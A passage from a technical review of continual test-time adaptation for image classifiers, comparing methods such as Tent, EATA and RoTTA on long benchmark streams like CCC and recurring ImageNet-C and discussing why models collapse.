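All three learning methods were more accurate than batch statistics alone but much worse calibrated. The poor calibration matters for later updates because, in the two-class calculation, an entropy step makes an overconfident model worse.

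In a separate test, Tent adapted a vision transformer to 80% of a set of images with heavy Gaussian noise, and the researchers tracked the model's performance on the other 20%. Accuracy and calibration both deteriorated rapidly after Tent converged. The corruption stayed the same throughout, so changing conditions cannot have caused the decline.

### Forgetting as a separate measurement

Niu and colleagues measured forgetting by testing an adapted ResNet-50 on clean images. For reference, they ran Tent on the clean images starting from the source weights. Prediction counts and calibration on the current images do not reveal forgetting.

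Adaptation stayed on during the clean test, so the model was updated about 780 times over the 50,000 clean images, at 64 images a batch. The result therefore combines earlier forgetting with any recovery or further forgetting during the test.

Tent lost more clean accuracy when it never restarted than when it restarted before each corruption, which suggests that forgetting grows with the number of steps. It also lost more at higher severities. Once Tent without restarts had fallen to 0% accuracy on both clean and corrupted images, the clean test no longer measured forgetting separately from collapse.

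Two models can perform about equally well on the current condition but differ widely in how much they have forgotten. When EATA and ETA were restarted before each corruption, their average errors at the highest severity were 52.2% and 51.9%, respectively. Yet in a test with Gaussian noise, EATA kept much higher clean accuracy than ETA.

### Does long adaptation also reduce the ability to learn?

*Plasticity* is a network's ability to keep learning from new data. Networks trained with labels on a long series of changing tasks can gradually lose it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Maintain Plasticity in Long-timescale Continual Test-time Adaptation* that continual test-time adaptation has the same effect.

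In one experiment, some models adapted without interruption while others periodically returned to their source weights. After a reset, accuracy first dropped, then recovered and overtook that of the uninterrupted model. On 902,200 images from the middle difficulty of CCC, EATA reached 39.1% without resets and 43.1% with a reset every 750 steps. The source model gets only about 17% at this difficulty, so resetting improved EATA's accuracy even though it had not collapsed.

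The claim is questionable because Wang, Li and colleagues measure plasticity by accuracy, and a model with already damaged weights scores badly even if it learns as quickly as before. A cleaner test would expose a long-adapted model and a fresh copy to the same new condition and compare how much each improves from its own starting point.

The researchers also tracked *label flips*, which are images whose predicted class changed when they were run through the model before and after a step. They gave flips more weight when the model had been confident and when its confidence in the new class had risen, then smoothed the score with a moving average. The score fell at first and later began to fluctuate. In the run they plot, accuracy was lowest around the time the fluctuations started.

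They interpret the fluctuations as a sign of lost plasticity. This fits poorly with their definition of plasticity as the ability to adjust predictions, because a model that had lost that ability should flip between predictions less often. The fluctuations may instead reflect unstable updates. A low score is also ambiguous, because a model that gives every image the same label never flips. Counting only the flips from right to wrong answers would remove this ambiguity, but that requires labels.

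### Which signals work without labels

Most of these signals need no labels for the incoming images, but several need something else that a deployed system may lack:

| Signal | Labels for the incoming images? | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Share of predictions per class | No | The expected mix of classes |
| Size of the adapted weights | No | The source weights |
| Silhouette score | No | A suitable number of clusters |
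| Shift distance | No | Mean feature vectors from the source data |
| Label flips | No | The previous step's weights and a shared set of images |
| Distance to the true class's weights | Yes | None |
| Calibration error | Yes | None |
| Clean accuracy | No | Stored, labelled clean images |

Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues turned flips into an estimate of accuracy. They reasoned that images on which the source model does well already form good clusters, so adaptation should change few of their labels. They recorded the source model's predictions for 1,000 images, adapted it for 1,000 steps, and added up the confidence percentiles of the images whose labels had changed. If x is this sum, the estimated accuracy in per cent is

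0.00036x² − 0.32x + 75.66

With no flips, the estimate is 75.7%, close to ResNet-50's accuracy on clean photographs. With a sum of 100, the estimate is 47.3%. Across 23 datasets, the estimates were off by an average of 5.75 percentage points.

Fitting the curve takes labelled clean and corrupted images, but only once, before deployment. The formula estimates the source model's accuracy on the new images, which indicates how hard the current conditions are. A low estimate does not mean that the adapted model has collapsed.

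## How long must a test stream be to reveal collapse?

Researchers have labels for their benchmarks, so they can detect collapse by comparing the adapted model's accuracy with the source model's, but only if the test runs long enough for collapse to happen. Until 2023, the usual long test on ImageNet was *concatenated ImageNet-C*, which runs through the 15 corruptions one after another at the highest severity. With 50,000 images per corruption, it has 750,000 in total, or about 11,700 steps. A camera taking 30 images a second would produce that many in about seven hours.

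### Why concatenated ImageNet-C misled the field

The stream was long enough to reveal Tent's collapse: its accuracy averaged 15.6%, below the source model's 18.0%. Several newer methods stayed well above the source model, which researchers took as evidence of stability. Press and colleagues ran the same methods on longer streams and found that most were also collapsing, but more slowly.

Average accuracy can hide a collapse if the test stream ends soon after it. Suppose a model classifies 45% of images correctly for 10,000 steps and then collapses to 1%. Its average accuracy is 38.6% over 11,700 steps, which looks like a success, but 4.8% over 117,000 steps.

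Short streams are even harder to interpret because the corruptions differ in difficulty. The source model is far more accurate in heavy fog than in heavy Gaussian noise, so a drop in accuracy may come from a damaged model or just from a harder corruption. Results also depend on the order of the corruptions. Over ten orders, Press and colleagues report a spread of ±3.5 points for Tent and ±7.7 points for SLR, whose loss keeps its gradient at high confidence.

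The stream also changes conditions only abruptly, at 14 points. Some outdoor changes are gradual, such as dusk falling or dust collecting on a lens, and a method might cope with one kind of change but not the other.

### How CCC is built

Press and colleagues designed CCC to fix all three problems. They generate a stream as follows:

1. **Finer severities.** CCC interpolates ImageNet-C's severity settings to get 21 levels, from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25.
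2. **Pairs of corruptions.** Each image receives two corruptions, one after the other, each with its own severity.
3. **Calibration.** An unadapted ResNet-50 classifies 5,000 validation images under every combination. There are 15 × 14 ordered pairs and 21 × 21 severity settings, or 92,610 combinations, which makes 463 million corrupted images.
4. **A path between two corruptions.** The stream starts with the first corruption alone and ends with the second alone. Each move either lowers the first severity by 0.25 or raises the second by 0.25. The algorithm looks for a path on which the source model's accuracy stays near a target, which is 34% for CCC-Easy, 17% for CCC-Medium and 2% for CCC-Hard.
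5. **Images.** At each point on the path, the algorithm draws 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 validation images, crops and flips them at random, and corrupts them.
6. **The next path.** The second corruption becomes the starting point of a new path to another corruption, and so on until the stream has 7.5 million images, or about 117,000 steps.

There are 27 streams, one for each combination of three difficulties, three speeds and three random orders. The source model's accuracy stays nearly constant on them, so a lasting fall in the adapted model's accuracy suggests that adaptation has damaged the model. The calibration used a ResNet-50, but an unadapted vision transformer's accuracy was also stable on the streams.

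A path between two corruptions has 23 points on average in CCC-Easy and 34 in CCC-Medium. In CCC-Hard it always has 41, the number needed to take one corruption from full severity to zero and then the other from zero to full severity. At the slowest speed, one such transition takes 205,000 images, more than a quarter of the length of concatenated ImageNet-C. Even then, a stream contains about 37 transitions, so corruptions recur. The photographs also recur, because the validation set has only 50,000, and each appears about 150 times with varying crops and corruptions.

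### What the longer stream changed

These are the average accuracies that Press and colleagues measured with a ResNet-50:

| Method | Concatenated ImageNet-C | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Batch statistics only | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
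| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |

ETA was the best of these methods on the short stream and showed no sign of trouble there, but it got almost nothing right on CCC-Medium. CoTTA's accuracy was already falling on the short stream but was still above the source model's at the end, so it was unclear whether the decline would level off. On CCC, CoTTA did worse than the source model at every difficulty, as did SLR and two other methods, RPL and CPL.

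EATA was the exception because its penalty on weight changes kept it working on the long streams, though the penalty also left it two points below ETA on the short one. The other six learning methods all did worse on CCC than batch statistics alone, at every difficulty. On CCC-Easy, for instance, ETA did better than the source model but worse than batch statistics.

The choice of network can also hide a collapse. With a vision transformer, EATA was more accurate than the source model on concatenated ImageNet-C (44.4% against 40.1%) and fell below it only on CCC-Medium.

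A single long stream may still be misleading. SLR averaged 22.2% on CCC-Easy with a spread of ±18.4 points over nine streams, which suggests that it collapsed on some streams but not others. Length is also not enough if the task is too easy, as Tent's long run on CIFAR-10-C showed.

### Recurring streams

Hoang and colleagues lengthened the test more simply, with a *recurring stream* that goes through the same conditions 20 times. They compare the error from one pass to the next. Since the test images and corruptions are the same each time, a rising error must come from the model or from the order of the images. One pass has 150,000 images for CIFAR-10-C and 75,000 for ImageNet-C, where they used 5,000 images per corruption.

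The images also arrive in an order that groups them by class, which some methods cannot handle even on the first visit. For the others, the error developed as follows:

| Method and dataset | Source model | Visit 1 | Visit 3 | Visit 5 | Visit 10 | Visit 15 | Visit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoTTA, CIFAR-10-C | 43.5% | 24.6% | 29.6% | 38.2% | 54.1% | 61.7% | 70.3% |
| TRIBE, CIFAR-10-C | 43.5% | 15.3% | 16.6% | 16.7% | 18.0% | 18.2% | 18.0% |
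| RoTTA, ImageNet-C | 82.0% | 68.3% | 61.8% | 68.4% | 96.6% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| EATA, ImageNet-C | 82.0% | 60.4% | 65.4% | 79.1% | 96.9% | 98.7% | 99.0% |
| TRIBE, ImageNet-C | 82.0% | 63.6% | 64.9% | 69.6% | 79.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| ROID, ImageNet-C | 82.0% | 62.7% | 62.3% | 62.5% | 62.6% | 62.5% | 62.5% |

On ImageNet-C, RoTTA's error fell by more than six points over the first three visits, so anyone running a short test would have concluded that it was still learning. The error of RMT, another method in the comparison, fell from 72.3% to 68.3% over the first eight visits, then rose to 76.8% by the fourteenth.

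TRIBE provides the clearest example of how a test can miss collapse by stopping too early. After ten visits, it had processed 750,000 images, the same number as in concatenated ImageNet-C, and its error was still below the source model's. Its error rose to 85.0% on the next visit and 99.4% two visits later.

On CIFAR-10-C, TRIBE had the lowest error of any method on every visit. Its error rose by less than three points over 3 million images, which could be mistaken for noise. The decline in performance became clear only when Hoang and colleagues extended the stream to 40 visits.

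The number of images before a method first did worse than the source model varied a good deal:

| Method | Dataset | First visit worse than the source model | Images seen by the end of that visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoTTA | DomainNet | 4 | 291,000 |
| EATA | ImageNet-C | 6 | 450,000 |
| RoTTA | ImageNet-C | 7 | 525,000 |
| TRIBE | ImageNet-C | 11 | 825,000 |
| RoTTA | CIFAR-100-C | 6 | 900,000 |
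| RoTTA | CIFAR-10-C | 7 | 1,050,000 |
| TRIBE | CIFAR-10-C | None in 20 | More than 3,000,000 |

No single stream length suits every method. A run without collapse is evidence of stability only for that many images under those conditions. Extrapolating from a gradual rise in error is risky, because TRIBE's error jumped from 79.8% to 99.4% in three visits.

The failure could have been an artifact of repeating the corruptions in the same order. Hoang and colleagues therefore shuffled the order at each visit, using three random seeds, and RoTTA collapsed in much the same way. They also ran RoTTA for 80,000 steps on one CCC-Medium stream, where the classes arrive in random order. Its average error rose above the source model's 83% between steps 6,700 and 13,400, and was close to 100% by step 40,000.

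### Running the methods in one codebase

In 2026, Lim and colleagues re-ran more than a dozen methods instead of copying scores from earlier papers. They used a codebase from the developers of ROID, with a ResNet-50 and, for the methods whose papers had reported results on one, a vision transformer. The ResNet-50 tests cover four kinds of stream:

- All 27 CCC streams.
- Concatenated ImageNet-C in ten random orders, both with the classes mixed and with images of the same class grouped together.
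- A recurring ImageNet-C with only four corruptions (three kinds of noise and low contrast), chosen because the source model gets less than 10% right on each. Twenty visits make 400,000 images.
- A recurring ImageNet-D109, which has clipart, infographics, paintings and sketches from 109 classes and also runs for 20 visits.

The re-run confirms that the short stream separates methods poorly. ROID and a related method, CMF, both scored 48.6% on concatenated ImageNet-C and were within a point of each other on CCC-Easy and CCC-Medium. On CCC-Hard, ROID scored 12.5%, while CMF scored 0.9%, below the source model's 1.3%.

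Because real conditions change at irregular intervals, Lim and colleagues also built versions with irregular timing. In one, each CCC corruption lasts for a randomly chosen 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 batches. On CCC-Easy, this changed the accuracy of ETA and ROID by less than half a point. On CCC-Hard, ROID's accuracy rose from 9.6% to 16.5%, so irregular timing is not always harder. This comparison used only one random order.

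Another version applies random durations and rapid switching to the recurring ImageNet-C. ETA's average fell from 35.9% to 35.3% in the milder setting and to 34.9% in the more dynamic one, while ROID's fell from 38.0% to 36.7% in both. Timing therefore mattered much less than length and difficulty for methods without a reset schedule.

The design has two weaknesses. The tables for CCC and concatenated ImageNet-C leave out batch statistics, so readers cannot tell whether a method gained anything by learning. Lim and colleagues also tuned their own method, an adaptive reset called ASR, on 5% of a CCC-Hard stream that is one of the nine in their results. The overlap is small, but the other methods were not given the same tuning on the hardest level.

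### Why scores from different papers do not compare

EATA scores 8.7% on CCC-Hard in the 2023 paper but 0.82% in the 2026 re-run. The source model scores between 1% and 2%, so EATA collapsed only in the re-run, where it did worse than the source model on eight of the nine streams.

Part of the explanation may lie in EATA's penalty on weight changes. To decide which weights matter most, the official code uses clean ImageNet validation images. Press and colleagues objected that a deployed method should have no access to such data, and used the first 2,000 images of the stream instead. They also tried two strengths for the penalty:

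| EATA's accuracy | Concatenated ImageNet-C | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, penalty weight 2,000 | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| 2023, penalty weight 100 | 46.7% | 47.7% | 36.5% | 3.8% |
| 2026 re-run | 47.8% | 49.5% | 39.2% | 0.8% |

The weaker penalty did best on the separate corruptions that Press and colleagues kept for tuning, but they reported the stronger one because it did better on CCC itself. The 2026 scores look like the result of an even weaker penalty, with higher accuracy on the easier streams and failure on the hardest. This is only an inference, since other details of the code could have the same effect.

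ETA has no such penalty, but its scores also differ between the two papers. They are close on concatenated ImageNet-C, at 43.8% and 43.6%. On CCC-Medium, the 2023 score is 1.1%, while the re-run averages 19.0% over the nine streams, ranging from 3.4% to 28.4%. ETA's failure on CCC-Hard is well established, but how badly it fails on CCC-Medium differs between the papers.

Using the same stream does not remove the problem. Hoang and colleagues tested their own method, PeTTA, on the CCC-Medium stream with the fastest transitions and random seed 44, and it classified about 36% of images correctly over 80,000 steps. Lim and colleagues report 19.3% for PeTTA over 117,000 steps of the stream with the same settings. The longer run cannot account for the gap, because PeTTA would still have averaged about 25% if it had got every image wrong after step 80,000.

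Test streams with the same name can also differ substantially. On the recurring ImageNet-C stream used by Hoang and colleagues, EATA ends with 99% error. On the one used by Lim and colleagues, its accuracy rises from 31.3% on the first visit to 36.4% on the last. The first stream includes all 15 corruptions, has almost four times as many images, and groups them by class.

Papers use the name "CCC" for streams of very different lengths. The plasticity experiment of Wang, Li and colleagues used 902,200 images, about an eighth of the full stream. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) uses nine sets of 50,000 images per difficulty. Each set lasts about 780 steps, which at the slowest speed would cover only a quarter of one CCC-Hard transition. The source model's accuracy at the three difficulty levels is 37%, 26% and 1%, so the middle level is also noticeably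 easier than in the original CCC.

The paper notes that its CCC-Hard score for ROID with ASR is about seven points below the one in the 2026 re-run, and argues that the offset is roughly constant and does not change the ranking. This fits poorly with its own table, where ROID with ASR scores 15.4%, compared with 22.2% in the re-run, but plain ROID scores 13.9%, compared with 12.5%. Adding a reset every 1,000 steps helps ROID on the full-length CCC-Hard streams and slightly hurts it on the short ones, as expected if the short streams end before there is much damage to undo.

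Labels for other benchmarks and methods also need care. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* describes its "CIN-C" stream as CIFAR-10-C, but the source model's 81.9% error on it matches the usual figure for ImageNet-C. In Hoang and colleagues' experiments, "RDumb" means RoTTA with a reset every 1,000 images, whereas the original RDumb is ETA with a reset every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images.

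Comparisons within one table are safer, provided that the source model and batch statistics are in it.

### What synthetic corruptions leave out

CCC draws its photographs at random, so consecutive images share only the corruption, while consecutive frames from a fixed camera show nearly the same scene. Real weather also changes what is in the picture, since rain brings out umbrellas and headlights. A synthetic corruption only alters the pixels of an existing photograph.

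CCC holds difficulty constant, which makes its results easy to interpret, but in most deployments bad conditions alternate with good ones. Because a CCC stream never returns to clean images, it cannot show whether a period of clean images would repair an adapted model or let it drift further. The methods differ most on CCC-Hard, but the source model classifies only one in 70 images correctly there, and few operators would keep using such a classifier. A failure on CCC-Medium therefore matters more in practice.

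Errors can also accumulate on images without synthetic corruptions. On ImageNet-D109, Lim and colleagues found that ETA's accuracy fell from 41.2% on the first visit to 34.2% on the twentieth, close to the source model's 32.5%, while ROID's stayed at 46%. Hoang and colleagues used clipart, paintings and sketches from DomainNet, a similar collection, and found that RoTTA's error rose from 44.3% to 85.3%. But both streams are long only because they repeat a fixed collection, and a camera is unlikely to encounter a switch from paintings to sketches.

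None of these evaluations uses a long recording. Hoang and colleagues motivate recurring streams with the example of a surveillance camera that records the same changes of light every day, but they test no such footage. In 2023, Press and colleagues reported that the longest datasets used for test-time adaptation had hundreds of thousands of labelled images, and that others were collections of video clips lasting 10 to 20 seconds. A test for collapse does not need a label for every frame, which limits the cost of labelling a long recording. A random sample of 1,000 labelled frames from each month would give that month's accuracy to within about three percentage points for both the adapted and source models.

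## Which conditions make collapse likely, and when does adaptation stay stable?

Consecutive frames from a camera usually show the same few kinds of object, whereas most benchmarks shuffle the classes. On a stream that groups images by class, some methods do worse than the source model from the start, before errors can accumulate. Batch size, the severity of the distribution shift, the type of normalisation layer and the learning rate also affect whether a model collapses.

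### Batches dominated by a few classes

Batch statistics correct for fog because fog shifts every image in the batch, and subtracting the batch mean removes that shift. If the images share a class, the subtraction also removes evidence for that class.

Take an invented channel that responds to legs. On clean images, ships give values of 0.8 or 1.2 and deer 2.8 or 3.2. After normalisation, ships are negative and deer positive. Fog then adds 4 to every value:

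| Foggy image | Raw value | Normalised with stored statistics | With a mixed batch | With a batch of ships only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship 1 | 4.8 | +2.7 | −1.2 | −1.0 |
| Ship 2 | 5.2 | +3.1 | −0.8 | +1.0 |
| Deer 1 | 6.8 | +4.7 | +0.8 | |
| Deer 2 | 7.2 | +5.1 | +1.2 | |

With the stored statistics, every image looks like a deer. Using the mixed batch's statistics restores the correct signs. In the batch of ships, the standard deviation is only 0.2. Dividing by it magnifies a trivial difference between two ships to the size of the usual difference between ships and deer, so ship 2 looks like a deer.

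Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *NOTE*, measured the effect with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity:

| Error on CIFAR-10-C | Classes shuffled | Classes grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 42.3% | 42.3% |
| Batch statistics only | 21.6% | 73.4% |
| Tent | 18.8% | 76.4% |
| CoTTA | 17.8% | 75.5% |
| NOTE | 20.1% | 21.1% |

Batch statistics alone cause most of the damage. Larger batches reduced it because they are more likely to contain a balanced mix of classes, but they also delay each prediction.

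Real recordings group classes strongly enough to cause the same problem. On driving footage with artificial rain, the source model had 12.3% error, compared with 35.4% for batch statistics and 39.6% for Tent. On accelerometer recordings of people's daily activities, the source model had 62.6% error, compared with 68.6% for batch statistics and 64.1% for Tent.

Gong and colleagues' method, NOTE, keeps the stored statistics unless an image's own statistics differ from them by more than chance would explain. It also trains on a memory of 64 images, chosen to balance the predicted classes. The researchers put NOTE's normalisation layers into the source model before training it, so their results do not cover a model already trained with ordinary batch normalisation.

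### Immediate failure and slow accumulation

Hoang and colleagues also grouped the images in their recurring CIFAR-10-C stream by class. On the first visit, CoTTA had 82.2% error and EATA 81.6%, compared with 43.5% for the source model and 90% for random guessing. RoTTA's error did not exceed the source model's until the seventh visit.

The tests by Gong and colleagues show that this kind of failure can occur without slow error accumulation. Recomputing the batch statistics changes no learned weights, so it cannot accumulate errors, yet it did far worse than the source model when the test samples were grouped by class. Resetting the weights cannot fix this failure because the next batch distorts the statistics again.

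RoTTA is designed to avoid the immediate failure. *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios* (2023) introduced it for streams that combine changing conditions with grouped classes. The method estimates its normalisation statistics more stably, keeps a class-balanced memory, and trains with a teacher and student, taking into account how old each stored image is. These measures kept its error low at first, but the error still rose over later visits, so handling grouped classes does not by itself prevent errors from accumulating.

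The two failures can also occur together. CoTTA's error rose from its already high starting point to 89.3% by the last visit.

### The number of classes

EATA failed immediately on CIFAR-10-C but only gradually on ImageNet-C, even though both streams grouped images by class. A likely reason is that ImageNet-C has 1,000 classes, so a batch of 64 images can still contain many of them.

Results from Lim and colleagues fit this explanation. They grouped the classes in concatenated ImageNet-C using the same setting that Gong and colleagues used on CIFAR-10-C. EATA's accuracy barely changed, from 47.8% to 47.5%, and ETA's stayed at 43.6%. When Gong and colleagues sorted ImageNet-C completely by class, the error of batch statistics rose from 76.0% to 96.9%. With 50 images per class, a sorted batch of 64 contains only two or three classes. The effect of grouping a stream by class can therefore range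 from negligible to severe.

The effect of the number of classes on slow accumulation is less clear. Lim and colleagues suggest that several methods declined on ImageNet-D109 because it has only 109 classes, which makes skewed predictions more likely. But its images also differ from those of the other benchmarks. The CIFAR results suggest the opposite, since Tent collapsed on the 15-corruption stream with 100 classes but not with ten. A fair test would use the same photographs and source model and vary only the number of classes in the stream.

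### Small batches and the normalisation layer

A small batch gives a noisy estimate of the mean and standard deviation. With a single image, batch normalisation averages only over positions within that image, so subtracting the mean removes information about how strongly a feature appears overall.

*Group normalisation* and *layer normalisation* avoid the dependence on other images. Group normalisation divides an image's channels into groups and computes statistics within each group, while layer normalisation computes them across an image's features. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* compares networks of all three types on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. These are Tent's accuracies:

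| Network and normalisation | Source model | One image per batch | Classes in order | 15 corruptions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch | 18.0% | 0.1% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| ResNet-50, group | 30.6% | 21.5% | 22.0% | 13.4% |
| Vision transformer, layer | 29.9% | 47.7% | 47.3% | 16.5% |

With batch normalisation, Tent did little better than guessing in all three conditions, although it reaches about 43% accuracy when classes are shuffled, batches contain 64 images and the model is reset before each corruption. Accuracy dropped severely when batches had fewer than eight images. The other two networks did better, but only the transformer beat its source model, in two of the three conditions. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the normalisation layer, because a transformer differs from a ResNet in many other ways.

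Batch size also affects the updates themselves. *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023) reports that Tent's results on CIFAR-10-C with layer normalisation varied considerably between batches of 1 and 16 images, but little between 16 and 128. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, a convolutional network's accuracy with Tent rose from 83.8% at batches of 32 to 85.1% at 128, then fell to 84.8% at 512, while its accuracy with batch statistics alone kept rising. Larger batches give better statistics but fewer updates for the same number of images, which may explain the small drop with Tent.

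The transformer's advantage also appears in longer runs on one image at a time. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) ran several methods through the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions with the classes shuffled. These included SAR, proposed in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, and ReCAP, a newer entropy-based method.

| Accuracy with one image per batch | ResNet-50 (group), restarted before each corruption | ResNet-50 (group), never restarted | Transformer (layer), restarted before each corruption | Transformer (layer), never restarted |
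|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 24.1% | 1.3% | 51.0% | 47.9% |
| EATA | 38.2% | 27.3% | 62.2% | 59.9% |
| SAR | 35.9% | 12.7% | 57.8% | 59.2% |
| ReCAP | 46.9% | 13.9% | 65.0% | 61.4% |

On the ResNet, every method in the table lost at least ten points of accuracy without restarts, and all but EATA fell well below the source model's accuracy of about 31%. On the transformer, the largest loss was under four points. Adaptation with single-image batches can therefore stay stable over 750,000 images, at least on the transformer.

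Class order can still harm a model that uses layer normalisation. When Hwang and colleagues presented each class as one block, EATA's accuracy on the never-restarted transformer dropped from 59.9% to 9.1%, while Tent's stayed at 48.9%. On longer and harder streams, adaptation can also leave a transformer less accurate than the source model. In the CCC tests of Lim and colleagues, ETA with a transformer scored 45.1%, 33.7% and 1.2% on the three difficulty levels, compared with 54.9%, 41.7% and 14.8% for the source model.

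### Mixed and severe shifts

In the mixed condition, images with noise, blur, fog and other corruptions arrive together. Batch normalisation applies one mean and standard deviation to images that need different corrections. The two networks with other normalisation layers avoid this problem, yet Tent did worse on both with mixed corruptions than with single images or ordered classes. The mixed run was also much longer, at 750,000 images without a restart, so mixing may not be the only cause.

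Severity made a large difference. On the mixed stream, Tent raised the transformer's accuracy from 53.8% to 70.2% at the middle severity but lowered it from 29.9% to 16.5% at the highest.

*Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* tracks the size of the gradients as Tent adapts a ResNet-50 with group normalisation to Gaussian noise. At the middle severity, it stayed within a steady range and the model worked well. At the highest severity, the gradients suddenly grew and then shrank almost to zero, as the model came to assign every image to the same class. The paper attributes the collapse to noisy images with large gradients, which its method tries to filter out.

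The source model's accuracy only roughly predicts the risk of collapse. In the class-ordered test with group normalisation, the source model correctly classified 47.4% of images with frost and 28.4% of pixelated images. Tent lowered accuracy on frost to 21.9% but raised it on pixelated images to 49.4%. The drop was even larger on fog, from 33.6% to 1.8%. Nielen and colleagues suggest a possible reason, which is that their source model already labelled a quarter of foggy images as geysers. A severe shift may be most dangerous when it makes the model assign many images to the same wrong class.

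Chance matters too. Hwang and colleagues repeated the fog test on the group-normalised ResNet-50 with 100 random image orders, restarting from the source model each time. They counted a run as collapsed if its accuracy fell below 5%:

| Method | Mean accuracy on fog | Runs that collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Tent | 1.5% | 100% |
| DeYO | 21.0% | 66% |
| SaTeen | 23.6% | 62% |
| ReCAP | 39.2% | 33% |
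| SAR | 33.2% | 0% |
| EATA | 46.2% | 0% |

Every run used the same images and starting weights, so the order of the images was enough to determine whether ReCAP worked or failed. Many of these studies use only three runs, and a method that collapses in a third of runs has about a 30% chance of completing all three without collapsing.

Mild shifts carry a smaller risk, but adapting to them can still reduce accuracy. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* reports that Tent improved accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by 24.9 points at the highest severity and 4.0 at the lowest. However, Tent did worse than the source model in six of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity. These were mainly slight changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, on which the source model was already at least 90% accurate. On the slightest brightness change, Tent lost 1.1 points. Replacing the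 stored statistics with batch statistics lost 0.8 points on its own, so most of Tent's loss came from replacing statistics that still worked.

### The learning rate

*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) found that results depended crucially on the learning rate and the number of passes over the data, for every model and method it examined. Inconsistent test settings across studies make published results even harder to compare. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) tries to address this with a common benchmark for ten algorithms.

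The safe range for gradient clipping, which caps the size of the gradients, can be narrow. In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, a transformer adapted to severe shot noise on test samples sorted by class. It barely improved on its source accuracy when each gradient value was capped at 0.001, and it collapsed when the cap was 0.005.

A hyperparameter setting that works on a short stream may also fail on a longer one. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024) found this when it compared ways of choosing settings without test labels. The margin between workable and poor settings was often small. Choosing settings with labelled source data avoided those that led to degenerate models, but accuracy was usually a few per cent lower than with the best settings.

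The two-cluster model took about ten times as long to reach the same biased state when the learning rate was ten times smaller. If real networks behave similarly, a short test cannot show whether a learning rate is safe or only delays collapse.

### What 256 stable batches can show

*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (August 2026) found no collapse over 256 batches of CIFAR-10-C, but the same caution applies. Each corruption lasted 32 batches, and only Gaussian noise and motion blur appeared twice. The reported accuracies are consistent with batches of 64, which would make 16,384 images in all.

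Tent's two-point gain the second time it was tested on Gaussian noise would then mean 41 more correct answers out of 2,048. On motion blur, its accuracy rose from 86.52% to 86.67%, which would be three more correct answers. Using batch statistics alone gave exactly the same accuracy both times on each corruption. Since that method carries nothing from one batch to the next, the same images probably returned in the same batches. If so, Tent had already trained on those images, and its improvement may come partly from that rather than from handling noise better.

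EATA's stability is weaker evidence because the model seems to have hardly learned, so it had little opportunity to accumulate errors. Across the full benchmark, its accuracy differed from that of batch statistics by an average of only 0.09 points, apparently because its filter rejected most images.

The run rules out immediate failure under these conditions, with a convolutional network, ten classes and no deliberate grouping by class, because damage like that on the grouped streams would have appeared within a few batches. But it is far too short to rule out slow error accumulation. It covers about a ninth of one round in the experiment by Lee, Das and colleagues, where Tent still beat the source model after the first round but had collapsed by the fiftieth.

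## Does rejecting unreliable predictions prevent collapse?

Discarding the least reliable predictions before the model trains on them works well in short runs, but on long, difficult streams it mostly delays collapse. This is because most filters use confidence to measure reliability, and a badly degraded model can assign high confidence to wrong predictions.

### The ETA rule

Niu and colleagues based ETA, the version of EATA without a weight penalty, on a small experiment. They sorted noisy ImageNet images by entropy, ran Tent on only those with the highest or lowest entropy, and tested the adapted model on all the images. Adapting on low-entropy images improved accuracy more, and adapting on very high-entropy ones could reduce it.

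ETA multiplies each image's entropy loss by a weight:

w = exp(E₀ − H) if H < E₀ and cos(p, m) < ε; otherwise w = 0

Here H is the entropy of the prediction, p is the list of predicted class probabilities, and m is a moving average of the predictions already used for training. For ImageNet, the threshold E₀ is 0.4 × ln 1000, or about 2.76, which is 40% of the maximum possible entropy. The similarity limit ε is 0.05. Three images that pass the similarity test would get these weights:

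| Entropy H | E₀ − H | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.76 | 5.8 |
| 2.7 | 0.06 | 1.1 |
| 3.0 | −0.24 | 0 (rejected) |

The threshold is fairly lenient. A prediction spread evenly over 15 of the 1,000 classes has an entropy of 2.71 and passes, while one spread over 16 classes just fails. The weight reaches its maximum of 15.8 when the prediction puts all its probability on one class.

Niu and colleagues added the similarity test to save computation, since similar predictions produce similar gradients. The test also limits how much any one class can influence the updates. If m is spread evenly over the other classes, the algorithm rejects a fully confident prediction when its class makes up more than about 0.16% of m. Each class would make up 0.1% if m were spread evenly over all of them.

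On the heaviest Gaussian noise, the entropy part of the rule cut Tent's error from 71.6% to 65.7% and used 53% of the images for training. Adding the similarity test lowered the error only slightly further, to 65.0%, but reduced the share of images used to 38%.

### Flat minima

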